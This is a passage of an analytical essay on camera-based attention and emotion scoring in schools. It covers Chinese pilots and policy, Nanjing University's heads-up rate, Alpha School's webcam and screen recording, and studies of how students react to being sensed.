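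A Hanwang technician told Sixth Tone that he was unimpressed by Hikvision's 80 scans per 40-minute lesson, since Hanwang's CCS took 2,400 photographs in the same time. The rate affects what is recorded. If a pupil puts her head down for ten seconds, Hikvision's system has a one in three chance of scanning her in that position, and that scan then represents half a minute of the lesson. Hanwang's camera would take about ten pictures of her. But if the software mistakes a lowered head for sleep, it will probably do so in all ten, much as the detector in the earlier example kept misreading Tom.

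### What "94.08 percent" focus can mean

Hanwang Education's general manager, Zhang Haopeng, opened the app and read out a report on one pupil. That week the pupil had spent 94.08% of class time focusing, compared with an average of 84.64% for his year. He had spent 4.65% of the time writing, which was "10.57 percent lower" than the average. He had answered one question in English lessons.

In a 40-minute lesson, 94.08% is 2,258 of the 2,400 photographs, and the other 142 cover a little under two and a half minutes. A week of lessons produces enough photographs to report the share of labels to two decimal places, but the labels themselves may be wrong. If the software misread one photograph in twenty, the figure could be off by as much as five percentage points.

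None of the five categories has the name "focus", so the software must derive it from the others. The report's own numbers hint at how. If "10.57 percent lower" means percentage points, the average pupil in the year spent 15.22% of class time writing, and focus and writing together almost fill the lesson:

| | Focus | Writing | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| This pupil | 94.08% | 4.65% | 98.73% |
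| Average for the year | 84.64% | 15.22% | 99.86% |

This may be a coincidence. If it isn't, writing doesn't count as focus but nearly everything else does, since focus and writing together take up all but about three seconds of the average pupil's lesson. The pupil would then have scored above his year's average for focus mainly because he wrote less. The phrase could also mean that he wrote about a tenth less than an average of 5.2%, in which case writing may well count as focus. A parent using the app can't tell whether 94.08% means that her son is paying more attention or taking fewer notes.

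Even a clearer definition would describe only posture. He Shanyun, who researches education at Zhejiang University, pointed out that a pupil with his head in his desk may be looking for a pen, and that two pupils talking may be discussing the teacher's question.

Zhang concluded from the report that the pupil didn't like answering questions in English and that his parents and teacher should perhaps do something. One answer in a week is weak evidence, since a pupil in a class of 50 usually speaks only when the teacher picks him. Zhang presented the app as a way to answer parents who crowd round teachers after school to ask whether their son fell asleep again. But a teacher who answers that question can add that the boy had been ill. Guo Yuzhuo, a teacher at Niulanshan with over 20 years' experience, was quite impressed by CCS but complained that its reports were mostly numbers, whereas teachers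 wanted to know what the numbers meant.

### Who knew and who agreed

Zhang told Sixth Tone that the pupils knew about the system and that nobody could use it without their consent. At Niulanshan, a 16-year-old who asked to go by the name Jason Todd found out from social media in September 2018, when he saw a photograph of a classroom and recognised his own school's badge. Coloured rectangles surrounded the pupils' faces, with labels such as "Focused" and "Distracted". The reporter later met six boys whose faces had been photographed, and only Jason knew why.

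Guo confirmed that the school hadn't told its students. She said it would inform parents "when it's time to do so", because it wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant families. Hanwang's technician said that informing students was the school's job and that the company could only suggest asking for consent. Guo's account is the most credible of the three, since it reflected badly on her own school. Under the arrangement she and the technician described, the company could promise consent without checking for it.

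Pupils in Hangzhou knew about the system because a teacher had demonstrated it in class, but the school never asked for their agreement. Its vice principal said the system respected privacy because it recorded facial data and didn't display faces. The vice principal overlooked the scores on the wall, where classmates could see something that previously only a teacher might have noticed. In Radio Free Asia's *High School Students in Eastern China to Get Facial Monitoring in Class*, a teacher at the school called the installation a free trial to improve teaching and suggested that children who felt watched were making too much of it.

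Hu Lin, a law professor in Shanghai, thought parents wouldn't stand up to a school that can punish or expel their child. Jason feared his score would one day count towards university admission. He had no evidence of such a plan, but the school had told him nothing, so he couldn't rule it out. His mother at first approved of the cameras because she hoped the school would watch its pupils more closely, but when he showed her the photograph, she said it looked like a prison.

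### How pupils and schools adapted

Zhang himself said that the pupils hated CCS. At a school in Chifeng, in Inner Mongolia, they unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams. In Hangzhou, where the scores were public, one pupil said that he and his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn in lessons. They concentrated on staying awake and then slept at their desks through the break. This is one anonymous pupil's account, but any score of this kind carries the risk that, once pupils know which postures count, it will partly measure how well they perform them.

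Zhang wasn't troubled that students might only pretend to listen. He said he respected anyone who could pretend for eight hours a day, and that the pretence might become a habit. One way to test this would be to compare exam results from before and after the installation. The vice principal in Hangzhou spoke of positive effects, but Sixth Tone quotes no figures for them.

The Hangzhou school later stopped scoring expressions and kept only a penalty for lying on the desk. The research on faces suggests that dropping the scores was sensible. At Niulanshan, the principal, Wang Peidong, found CCS "not very useful". He asked whether a teacher standing at the front really needed AI to notice that a student was asleep. He had let Hanwang install it because Zhang was a former pupil who wanted to experiment and the school didn't have to pay.

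None of the seven schools had paid for the cameras, because government incentives to local education bureaus covered the installations. The reporter estimated that equipping a school with 36 classrooms would have cost at least 1.38 million yuan (about $200,000). The number of schools with such cameras is therefore poor evidence that they help, since a principal who expects little from them has no financial reason to refuse.

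### Student profiles in national policy

Since these pilots, the central government has adopted the student profile as a goal. The Ministry of Education's *White Paper on China's Smart Education* (2025) proposes to "comprehensively track students' learning, practice, and daily life situations", build a profile of each learner and draw up a tailored plan. The English edition uses the term "learner profiles", while the Chinese original, *中国智慧教育白皮书*, uses *yonghu huaxiang*, or "user profile", which internet companies also use for their profiles of customers.

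The ministry says it aims to give every child teaching that suits them and to narrow the gaps between regions, between urban and rural areas, and between schools. These gaps are real. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that classes of 56 or more pupils are still common and that rural schools lack experienced teachers. A teacher with so many pupils will overlook some, and Zhang said he designed CCS for the average students teachers often ignore.

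The passage on profiles is in a chapter about the future, and the chapter on current practice gives more modest examples. A primary school in Shanghai uses AI to write a development plan for each pupil, a vocational university in Shenzhen profiles students from their coursework and progress, and a middle school in Beijing has a system that gives students personalised mental health advice. The ministry also reports that 38 regions, with more than 8,000 schools and 4 million students, are in a pilot that uses information technology to evaluate students more broadly than exams do, but this count doesn't show what each school records. The ministry doesn't mention cameras that score attention in any of its examples.

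Examples with cameras come from a different white paper, which the technology company Alibaba Cloud published a month later. ChinaTalk at first attributed them to the ministry and then printed a correction. Its notes on three of the schools show how far such descriptions can run ahead of the evidence:

- At a primary school in Wuhan, an AI system assessed more than 800 pupils and identified 15 with unhealthy emotional fluctuations and 3 with serious psychological problems. The pupils seem to stand in front of a machine from time to time, and the published account reads like publicity for the university that owns it.
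- A Beijing primary school supposedly combines classroom behaviour, homework and exam results into comprehensive profiles and also monitors emotions. The school does test AI tools, but other news coverage doesn't mention profiles that use biometric data.
- A primary school in Chengdu supposedly films expressions to measure attention. ChinaTalk found no other source for this.

The Wuhan figures also can't show whether the screening worked, since they include neither false alarms nor missed cases.

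China's Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* in April 2026. The plan goes further than the white paper. It instructs the education system to establish digital records for students and to adapt learning paths to each student's abilities, characteristics and interests. It also calls for profiles built through big data analysis, in connection with wider use of "smart terminal devices". The plan promotes both "vertical" evaluation, which follows a student through the entire process of learning, and "horizontal" evaluation, which covers moral, intellectual, physical, aesthetic and labour education. It aims for AI and education to be deeply integrated by 2030.

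Evaluating the whole process has some appeal in a country where one university entrance exam can decide so much, because a bad day would matter less for a student with years of good work. But it could also make practice attempts count, which was Zeide's worry about data-driven platforms. The ministries seem aware of part of this danger, since they list exam-oriented "rat races" among the problems to prevent.

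The ministries also want to prevent leaks of private information and set security standards for AI in education. But the plan sets no deadline for schools to delete a student's digital record, and it includes no procedure for the student to read, correct or refuse it. The plan provides for a data network that crosses departments, regions and platforms, but the ministries don't state whether it will carry individual student profiles.

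### What schools and universities have installed

These documents are poor evidence of what happens in classrooms. As ChinaTalk points out, a ministry white paper creates no legal duty and provides no funding, and local governments cover about 85% of public education spending. In 2022, one school paid iFlytek 1.74 million yuan for a full set of classroom software. Rural schools were short 8.5 million computers, according to a 2024 review.

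Some student records are already in use. Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) describes a mathematics class at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, where an AI program analysed several weeks of each student's participation, homework and quiz results. It then prepared questions for students at different levels, which teachers revised before using. Xinhua is the state news agency and gives no results, but this arrangement at least lets teachers who know the students correct what the program produces from their profiles. The Beijing education commission's notice on the 2025 "Data Elements X" contest is more ambitious, inviting entrants to test early warnings of mental health problems based on several kinds of emotion sensing. This is a competition topic and doesn't show that any school has such a system.

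The best-documented recent installation is at Nanjing University, which installed its system in 113 classrooms in the summer of 2026. In *Nanjing University responds to "smart classroom" controversy* (2026), Wang reports that the contract was worth over 31.5 million yuan and that the tender specified face detection, face recognition, head counts and a "heads-up rate", the share of students whose heads are raised. In autumn the university told students that it would use the system to record attendance for a week. One teacher warned a class that the attendance data would directly affect their marks and that they might lose the right to take the exam.

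A screenshot that then spread online showed a lecture with 159 expected students, 95 present, 70 late and a heads-up rate of 92.63%, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026). That rate is 88 raised heads out of 95. A blogger translated by the site called it absurd to treat the rate as a measure of attention. It also excludes the 64 students who didn't come, which was the lecture's more obvious problem.

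Nanjing University (2026) replied on 4 November that attendance would not affect marks and that the screenshot came from online supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. It said it had stopped counting raised heads because students now learn in more varied ways in class. It also said the system doesn't collect facial data or recognise faces in teaching "without authorisation", but didn't say who could authorise this. The denial covers how the university uses the system but doesn't address what the equipment can do. According to China Newsweek's *Only when talk turns to friends and romance do students look up* (2026), the specifications included automatic roll calls, which would normally require the software to identify who is in the room. A heads-up rate for a whole lecture hall is not a student profile, but a system that also recognised faces could turn it into one.

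Caixin's *Dispute over Nanjing University's AI "heads-up rate"* (2026) found that several other universities had introduced systems similar to Nanjing's, and China Newsweek names Jiangnan University and two others. Teachers are often the weaker party in these cases. At one school of Wuhan University, which relied on human inspectors, attendance and raised heads made up 30% of the assessment of classroom teaching. A lecturer who came in the university's bottom ten twice in a row lost the role of main teacher for the next term. Lecturers under such rules have good reason to make students look up, whether or not it helps them learn. Ma (2026), in *Why is the public so sensitive about the "university heads-up rate"?*, recalls a 2025 magazine report in which universities reminded students to raise their heads because a camera was filming.

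In *Why do universities check the heads-up rate?* (2026), the education commentator Chen Zhiwen defends university managers' concern about inattention. A well-known supplier demonstrated a function for measuring the heads-up rate at a trade fair more than ten years ago, and the audience welcomed it because inattention was already common. Chen blames the problem on universities' reluctance to fail anyone and on their expansion, which means they now admit many students without the habit of independent study. If he is right, stricter exams and more practical courses would help more than cameras. He too doubts that monitoring can solve the problem.

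Some percentages cited in this debate have weak support. Chen writes that 80% of students in many classes ignore the lecture, but his source is one teacher describing one provincial university. ChinaTalk, citing an education journal, reports that at least 63% of school pupils have received spam calls because of data leaks. It gives no sample or method, and a survey could not easily establish that a call resulted from a leak, let alone a leak of school records.

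### Chinese rules on faces and children's data

When Hanwang and Hikvision ran their pilots, Hu Lin told Sixth Tone that China had no law on facial recognition. China has since passed the Personal Information Protection Law (2021), which treats biometric data and all data about children under 14 as sensitive and gives people rights to see and correct what an organisation holds about them. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) added rules specific to this technology, which took effect on 1 June 2025.

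According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?*, an organisation that relies on consent must obtain it separately, and the consent must be fully informed and voluntary. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must agree. The firm also lists duties to encrypt the data and control access to it. The entry for *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, mentions impact assessments and a duty to register large collections of facial data with the authorities. Niulanshan took pictures of pupils' faces without telling them the purpose, so it could hardly claim to have their consent under these rules. A pupil of 16 can now consent without a parent, but Hu's point about the school's power over families applies to her too.

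The measures cover only facial recognition that identifies a person, according to Hunton's *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), so classroom software that counts raised heads without identifying anyone seems to fall outside them. They also exempt research and algorithm training, which the translators of the Cyberspace Administration's text call a loophole that apparently allows unrestricted use for those purposes. A company testing its product in a school, as Hanwang did at Niulanshan, might argue that it is doing research, though the argument would be weaker once teachers and parents received the scores. The measures regulate how organisations handle facial data but don't ban inferring emotions in schools, a practice that European Union law largely prohibits.

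For student data in general, the education ministry's 2025 standard recommends that guardians accept terms before a service collects data, and that they can later withdraw consent and ask for deletion. The standard is voluntary, ChinaTalk notes, and it recommends that services state how long they keep data but sets no maximum. ChinaTalk adds that schools routinely press parents to sign agreements granting broad powers over their children's data, which would make formal consent easy to get.

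After the dispute in Nanjing, Beijing Youth Daily's *Smart classrooms must not become tools for monitoring lessons* (2026) complained that there were still no clear rules on which classroom data a university may collect, who may use them and how long it may keep them. The newspaper supports smart classrooms but wants universities to consult teachers and students first. Nanjing University had defended its project by citing an expert review and a public tender. Its statement did not mention consulting students, and several students told reporters that nobody had asked them.

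## Webcam, screen and eye-tracking records at Alpha School

Families at Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, know that the school records their children. They choose the school, usually pay high fees, and sign a "Data Collection Consent Form", which the admissions booklet lists among the papers for a child's trial day. Alpha School is therefore a favorable case for the argument that free choice can make continuous recording fair.

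### Teaching by software

MacKenzie Price co-founded the school in Austin, Texas, in 2014. Joe Liemandt, a software billionaire, later put $1 billion into the school and its teaching platform, according to The Texas Tribune, aiming to reach a billion students.

Pupils work on laptops for about two hours each morning and spend the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Adults called guides motivate them but don't plan lessons or grade homework. Edward Nevraumont, who moved his family to Austin so his children could attend, found no chatbot in what the company calls an AI tutor. In *Your Review* (2025), he describes software that sets each child's daily lessons, mostly in existing programs such as IXL, and brings topics back just before the child is likely to forget them.

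Alpha planned to grow from a dozen campuses to roughly 50 in the 2026 school year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*. Arshad (2026) reported in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* that it had about 1,500 students by November. More than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina also use Alpha's platform, so the platform now has more users in public schools than in Alpha's own.

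### What the laptops record

WIRED reported on Alpha's monitoring in October 2025. 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* followed in 2026, drawing on leaked documents and former employees. Much of what the laptops collect was already in Alpha School's *Privacy Policy*, which in December 2024 listed these records:

| Source | What Alpha records | Stated purpose | Separate opt-out? |
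|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and apps | Every address visited, apps used, some answers and grades | Measuring time spent on lessons | No |
| Screen | Screenshots and continuous video | Seeing how a pupil solves a problem, catching cheating | No |
| Keyboard and mouse | Activity, but not the exact keys | Noticing when a pupil is idle | No |
| Computer sound | Audio from programs and websites | Making sense of the screen video | No |
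| Webcam | Continuous video | Checking eye contact, body language, distractions and cheating | Yes |
| Microphone | Sound in the room | Coaching pupils who reason aloud, noticing distractions | Yes |

Alpha compares the recordings to the game film that professional athletes study. It says it uses the webcam because it may otherwise be unable to tell academic struggles from other kinds. This is a serious argument, because video might recover context that a log loses. A log shows only that a pupil got four questions wrong, while a video might show that she was crying or repeatedly interrupted.

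But Alpha also uses the camera to judge attention. Nevraumont writes that the computers track pupils' eyes and can tell whether a child was distracted and how much effort she put into reading the feedback on her mistakes. According to Education Week (2025), an affiliated school said in its application for public funding that the AI also analyses "emotional feedback via webcam". *2 Hours With AI Versus 6 With Teacher* notes that Alpha has shared few details about its AI, so parents can't check how accurate these judgements are. In the tests described earlier, detectors of mind wandering that used gaze data collected at home did little better than guessing.

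In its policy, Alpha also reserves the right to collect biometric data, for example by adding sleep trackers. *My So-Called Alpha School* (Riley, 2026) describes posts by Alpha high school students about an exercise in which they watched, in front of classmates, recordings of their parents criticising them. To pass, a student had to keep her heart rate within 10% of its usual level. If her usual rate were 80 beats a minute, the upper limit would be 88, which she could exceed just by climbing stairs. Riley believes the accounts are genuine but thinks AI wrote at least part of some posts, so the details are uncertain.

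### How the software flags "anti-patterns"

Alpha calls habits that get in the way of learning, such as guessing or sitting idle, "anti-patterns." According to *Understanding and Addressing Learning Anti-Patterns*, a support page for 2 Hour Learning's platform, the software flags a pupil for guessing if she fails a game in the Amplify app twice within 90 seconds.

Which pupils this rule flags depends on how long each attempt at the game takes. A pupil who tries hard and fails twice gets flagged if an attempt takes 40 seconds, while one who guesses every time can avoid the flag if it takes two minutes. The page advises flagged pupils to take their time and work out why their answers were wrong, which assumes the flag was right.

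Flags seem to have mattered more in the past. Alpha School's page on flags states that they no longer stop a pupil from getting credit for a two-hour session and now only lead to guidance. A note on the page for support staff says that their list of anti-patterns came from an older version of the tracking software and that they have no official documentation for the new one. Support staff might therefore be unable to tell a parent why her daughter was flagged.

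Nevraumont describes one day from his daughter's dashboard. She spent 13 minutes on language arts and answered all 16 questions correctly. She spent 19 minutes on mathematics and got 6 out of 10. The system told her that she had spent too little time on mathematics, ignored explanations after mistakes and rushed the questions. Nevraumont wrote that it was no wonder she got only 60%.

The totals make it less clear that she "rushed." She took an average of 114 seconds per question in mathematics and 49 in language arts, where she made no mistakes. She may still have rushed, since mathematics questions can take longer and the 19 minutes may include an instructional video. But each comment linked to video of her face and screen at that moment, so her father could check. The videos give more context than a score on a classroom wall in Hangzhou, but they also require the company to keep footage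 of a child making mistakes.

WIRED reported that the software flagged a pupil working at home and sent her a video of herself. A webcam can show that a child has turned away from the screen or is talking, but not what has happened outside the picture. At school, a guide in the room might see the reason. At home, a parent may have called the girl, or a younger brother may have needed help, and the camera may film him too, although he isn't an Alpha pupil. The clip at least showed her what the system had recorded.

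Webcam recording was on unless parents opted out. They could allow it everywhere, allow it only at school, or refuse it. The school-only option would have stopped webcam recording in her home, but not screen recording. Home use isn't rare. Alpha sets no compulsory homework, but guides and parents told WIRED that pupils stayed up late working towards their targets.

### Recordings in an open folder

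Alpha kept videos of pupils in a Google Drive folder that anyone with the link could open, according to *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, the charity Privacy International's summary of the 404 Media investigation. 404 Media also found a spreadsheet, open to everyone at the company and anyone else with the link, that listed pupils by name and grade, together with recordings of their screens, their remote tutors and their faces. One employee said that staff could simply go there and watch students, and that more parents would opt out if they understood this.

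The recordings were less public than an ordinary web page because a stranger could hardly have guessed the link, but people forward links, and employees can keep them after they leave. The arrangement also clearly breached contextual integrity. Parents had agreed that Alpha could share data with staff, suppliers and contractors for their work, and contractors had to keep it confidential. Anyone with the link could open the recordings without meeting those conditions.

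In a statement printed with WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), an Alpha spokesperson said the company "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its platform and student privacy practices, and is committed to the highest standards of data protection. The statement doesn't mention the folder or who could open it.

### One company in every role

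Alpha teaches the pupils, records them, judges their habits and develops the software used for all three. Its privacy policy allows it to use the data it collects for research and to improve its products. Carl Hendrick, a senior scientist at the company, says in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that in five or ten years, people will train AI models on "all of kids' misconceptions and problems", much as self-driving cars learn from miles on the road. Better lessons would benefit future pupils, but the company also has a commercial reason to record more than it needs to teach its current ones.

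The combination of roles matters most when the software is at fault. According to internal documents found by 404 Media, some AI-generated lessons did "more harm than good". In the log, a pupil who fails a question because it is badly written looks the same as one who doesn't understand the subject.

A New York parent describes such a case in an essay on Alpha School's own website. The software asked the parent's daughter to summarise a recipe for cinnamon rolls in a paragraph with a topic sentence, details and a conclusion. It then rejected her topic and concluding sentences because they contained no steps from the recipe. The parent wrote to the girl's guide one evening, and within about twelve hours a specialist had explained how to get a different passage and told the developers. The school corrected the mistake quickly, but only because a person noticed that the task made no sense.

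The same parent reports that Alpha rebuilt its software in the summer of 2025 and that the new version didn't yet have a dashboard for parents. Parents could log in as the student and follow some subjects but not others. Nevraumont had relied on such a dashboard to check his daughter's feedback. Parents can therefore see the record only as long as the company maintains a way to view it.

Consent does little to balance these roles. Under the policy, a family agrees to the terms by using the school's laptop, and agrees to most later changes by continuing to use it. Parents may ask to see the data held about their child, and Alpha promises not to sell children's identifiable data. Alpha asks families who don't want data and technology used in this way to "please explore alternative options for your education".

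Parents can refuse the webcam, but their refusal has little effect if other families have agreed to it. Alpha warns that a pupil whose parents opt out will still appear in recordings from other pupils' laptops, and that nobody should expect privacy at school. The policy also leaves these choices to parents, so a fifteen-year-old who dislikes the camera has to persuade her parents, and they may value the reports it produces.

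### What outsiders can check about the results

Many families are pleased with the school. Nevraumont estimates that his children learned about three times as fast as their peers, though he doubts that the method would suit every child. The New York parent writes that the whole family would be crushed to go back to an ordinary school. Jennifer Gabler, a former mathematics teacher with three children at the campus in Brownsville, Texas, told Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson (*What if I told you this school had no teachers?*) that her youngest took up reading so eagerly that she did extra work at home. Parents who keep their children at the school are more likely to view it favourably, but these accounts are specific and include criticisms.

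Alpha School's analysis of its 2025–26 scores on Measures of Academic Progress (MAP), a test that many American schools use, puts its students at the 99th percentile in almost every grade. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote part of the analysis. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop MAP, told Scientific American that such results may reflect who attends the school more than what happens there.

Internal data obtained by the New York Times is more mixed. According to Arshad's summary, only 42% of students met Alpha's goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading, though a child who misses this demanding target may still learn faster than average. Among students who started in the lower half nationally in mathematics, only 37% met the goal by winter. The founders of a publicly funded, Alpha-affiliated charter school in Arizona predicted that 65% of pupils would be proficient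 in English and 60% in mathematics after a year. Preliminary results reported by The Texas Tribune were 28% and 10%.

Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford University, told Serfaty and colleagues that Alpha refuses to allow independent research. Alpha replied that its critics are unfamiliar with its approach and that it employs distinguished scientists of its own. Two former guides said their contracts included non-disclosure agreements, which the company says protect proprietary information.

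Even if nobody disputed Alpha's scores, they wouldn't show whether recording children's faces helps them learn. There is decent evidence for some other parts of the school's approach. In a randomised experiment at Harvard, for example, physics students who used an AI tutor had median gains more than twice as large as those of students taught in class. Alpha could test the webcam separately by switching it off for a random half of the pupils whose parents have agreed to it and comparing the two groups after a term.

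### Whether families can leave

A defender of Alpha could say that families who dislike the monitoring can leave, and some dissatisfied families have. Jessica Lopez withdrew her two daughters from the Brownsville school in 2024 because of the pressure to meet targets and the lack of human teaching, and several other families left around the same time. Alpha says it has since transformed the school. If complaints and departures contributed to this change, leaving gave parents some influence.

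Leaving was also difficult. When Lopez's daughters entered public school, she found that they had fallen behind, though Alpha denies that its teaching leaves such gaps. Nevraumont had moved across the country, and going back would have meant applying to schools again and having his children retake IQ tests. In its analysis of the 2025–26 scores, Alpha recommends showing hesitant parents that another private school would probably be "a statistically inferior academic environment". Families whose public school adopts the software may have no affordable alternative.

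Alpha can keep some of a child's records after the child leaves. Its 2024 policy allows it to keep some academic records permanently and others for up to four or five years. Webcam and microphone recordings have a shorter limit, which the policy doesn't specify. A family can ask for deletion when the child leaves, but Alpha may still keep academic records for the periods its policy sets, anything the law requires, and data it has combined and stripped of names.

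The company can also use its records in a dispute. When The Texas Tribune asked about WIRED's reporting on Brownsville, a spokesperson said that Alpha had given WIRED documents contradicting the article's central claims. She declined to share them with the Tribune because some of the strongest evidence involved "sensitive mental health records" and other data about children. Her refusal protected the children's privacy, but readers couldn't check the company's claim against the families' accounts. A family that had asked Alpha to delete its recordings might have had even less evidence to support a reply.

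## Two studies of how students react to being sensed in class

Most of what outsiders know about Alpha's monitoring comes from parents, former employees and the company, and very little from the pupils. In two studies, Bingyi Han, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, and several co-authors asked students about being sensed in class. In 2025 they collected stories about an imagined university, and in 2026 they ran an experiment with videos. Neither study used a working sensor, so both show how students expect to react.

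### Stories about a student called Charlie

In the story completion method, researchers write the opening of a story and participants continue it. Han and colleagues chose this method partly because testing an invasive system on real students could harm them, and partly because people may describe their fears more freely when they write about somebody else. The stories can't show what the writers would do themselves, so the researchers treat their findings as possibilities.

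The researchers wrote three story openings about a student called Charlie. In the first, Charlie walks into a lecture and hears classmates whisper about a new system that takes attendance by face recognition, reports students' emotions to the teacher and builds a personal "Education Profile" over the term. In the second, the class starts a group discussion, and the system also tracks voices and eye movements. In the third, the profile combines Charlie's marks with his expressions, gestures and voice, recommends what he should study and warns teachers if he seems likely to fail. Charlie is working on algebra he finds hard, and the participants had to write what happens next.

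Current students and recent graduates from China and Australia sent in 71 stories, 65 of them complete. The researchers recruited in two countries to look for cultural differences but found no substantial ones. They sorted the stories by theme and reported few counts, so the study is better evidence of which fears students have than of how common each fear is.

The openings may have influenced participants' stories. The researchers concede that words like "monitoring" could have encouraged gloomy ones, and in the first opening Charlie's classmates call the system "In-Class Surveillance". But the third opening describes the warning system as highly accurate, and participants still doubted that such software could judge students correctly.

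### Context, teachers and pretence

The most common worry was that the system would miss the circumstances behind what it recorded. In one story, it reports that a student looks bored, but he is actually tired from working a late shift. In another, a student who is ill still comes to every class and gets excellent marks, but receives the lowest score for his performance in class. A better camera would not have helped the first student, because his late shift was somewhere else the night before.

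Participants wanted teachers to have the final say because a teacher can ask what happened. In one story, a professor notices that a student's mediocre classroom score doesn't fit his impressive exam result, and invites him to explain. In another, a professor refuses to raise a student's mark and feels more justified because the system's data seem to come from an unbiased outsider. Both professors can overrule the software, but the second doesn't want to.

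A third professor used to watch for students who seemed disengaged and try to get a sense of what they were thinking. He now relies on the system to find them and no longer knows them well. This loss of context is less obvious because the software has made no mistake. Instead, the professor has stopped learning what he would need to know about his students to explain its data.

Some participants thought the same arrangement could also benefit students, because software could stop teachers from having favourites and give quiet students an equal share of attention. Han and colleagues reply that software can also be biased, and their point is supported by the fact that affect detectors are more accurate for some groups than for others. Still, teachers do have favourites, and even a biased detector might sometimes be fairer than they are.

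Many stories also describe students changing their behaviour. One student pretends to understand new material and works out the hard part at home, where no camera will record him struggling. Another exaggerates his weaknesses so that the software will send the teacher over. A third asks his classmates to look as bored as they can, hoping that a professor who only reads from slides will improve his lectures. One character unplugs the system in anger, as pupils in Chifeng did with their classroom cameras.

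### The Situated Changing Circle

Han and colleagues combine these reactions into a loop that they call the Situated Changing Circle. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A school installs a system that scores behaviour, such as looking at the teacher.
2. Students learn or guess which behaviour the system rewards.
3. They show more of that behaviour, whether or not they are learning more. Some do so deliberately, while others just become careful about their expressions.
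4. The system records the changed behaviour as if it were natural and bases its scores, warnings and recommendations on it. Developers may also use the data to train later versions.
5. Students notice that the results don't match what they know about themselves and their classmates. They trust the system less and feel freer to perform for it or sabotage it, which takes them back to the third step.

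One participant recognised this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

The loop may weaken with time. People often behave unusually well when first observed and later return to their normal habits, so some researchers wait before they start recording. Students might likewise forget about a camera, though probably less readily if the score affects their marks. Han and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how long such changes in behavior would last.

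For a record kept over years, the loop removes one of the few safe uses of a biased detector, which is comparing a pupil with her own past. Suppose that Mira, the invented pupil in the earlier example, learns to keep a calm face, so that the detector marks only 30% of her confusion instead of 70%, and 10% of her other moments instead of 20%. She then starts a harder course and is confused twice as often:

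| | Real confusion | Correct marks | False alarms | Profile shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 10% × 70% = 7% | 90% × 20% = 18% | 25% |
| After | 20% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 80% × 10% = 8% | 14% |

Mira's confusion has doubled, but her profile records a drop of almost half. A teacher who reads the profile two years later would conclude that the harder course suited her.

To correct the record, the school would need to know when Mira began to hide her confusion, and she has little reason to tell it. One of the stories describes the same problem from the student's side. A student finally gets high scores by gaming the system and looks forward to it finding his weaknesses, but then realises that his profile has been wrong since the start of the semester.

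The software might make fewer mistakes with more context, but Han and colleagues point out that it would need more information about students' backgrounds and psychological state. Students would then also have more information they wanted to hide.

### An experiment with six videos

The stories don't show which part of such a system students dislike. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated this by showing 132 students at Australian universities six short videos of an imaginary learning program. The students had to picture themselves solving puzzles in a tutorial. In two videos, the program decides that the student is struggling and either displays a hint or alerts the tutor, who comes over to help. The students weren't told how the program knows. In the other four, the program tracks the student's gaze or reads emotions from her face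 through the laptop camera, then gives a hint or alerts the tutor.

After each video, the students rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six were about learning, for instance whether the program would make it easier, and six were about feelings such as anxiety and enjoyment. The researchers reversed the scores for negative statements and averaged each group of six, so a higher number is always more favourable and 3 is neutral:

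| | Learning, with hint | Learning, with tutor | Feelings, with hint | Feelings, with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensing mentioned | 3.47 | 3.09 | 3.47 | 2.26 |
| Gaze or face sensing | 2.73 | 2.29 | 2.21 | 1.70 |

Sensing lowered all four averages substantially. The published test results imply that a randomly chosen rating from the videos without sensing would be more favourable than one from the videos with sensing about three times out of four. Average agreement with the statement about feeling anxious rose from 3.03 to 4.22.

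Students also disliked having a tutor sent to them. For feelings, being sent a tutor without any sensing scored about as badly (2.26) as getting a hint based on sensing (2.21). In their comments, 25 students mentioned embarrassment or being judged by others, and several wanted to decide for themselves when to ask for help. This complicates the argument, often made by supporters of student profiles, that a profile brings a teacher's help sooner. The researchers suggest that a private message offering help might avoid much of the embarrassment.

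Students' average responses to gaze tracking and emotion detection were almost identical, at 2.50 and 2.52 for learning and 1.94 and 1.97 for feelings, and none of the twelve statements showed a significant difference. The researchers had expected students to accept gaze tracking more readily because it seems less personal and is more clearly connected with learning. Sensing did not affect whether students thought the program would help them so much that they wouldn't really learn.

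One weakness is that the two videos without sensing always came first, so some of the drop may come from the contrast, or from students guessing what the researchers were interested in. The order probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since 78 students described discomfort with constant monitoring in their own words. The first two videos also had the advantage of not explaining the method. Han and colleagues recommend less intrusive signals, such as the time a student spends on a task, but they didn't test whether students would still like the hints after learning that the program was timing them.

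### Autonomy and privacy against learning

The students then compared six concerns in pairs and chose the one in each pair that worried them more. Each concern could win up to 660 comparisons. Having no choice about whether and how the technology is used won 515, and having no control over private information won 462. The concern that the technology might not help students learn won 261, and unfair treatment came last with 240.

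The researchers used these choices to estimate a strength for each concern with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking items from paired comparisons. The strengths were 0.39 for autonomy, 0.27 for privacy and 0.09 for learning. In this model, the probability that one concern beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Autonomy should therefore beat learning in about 81% of comparisons (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.09)), and privacy should beat learning in 75%.

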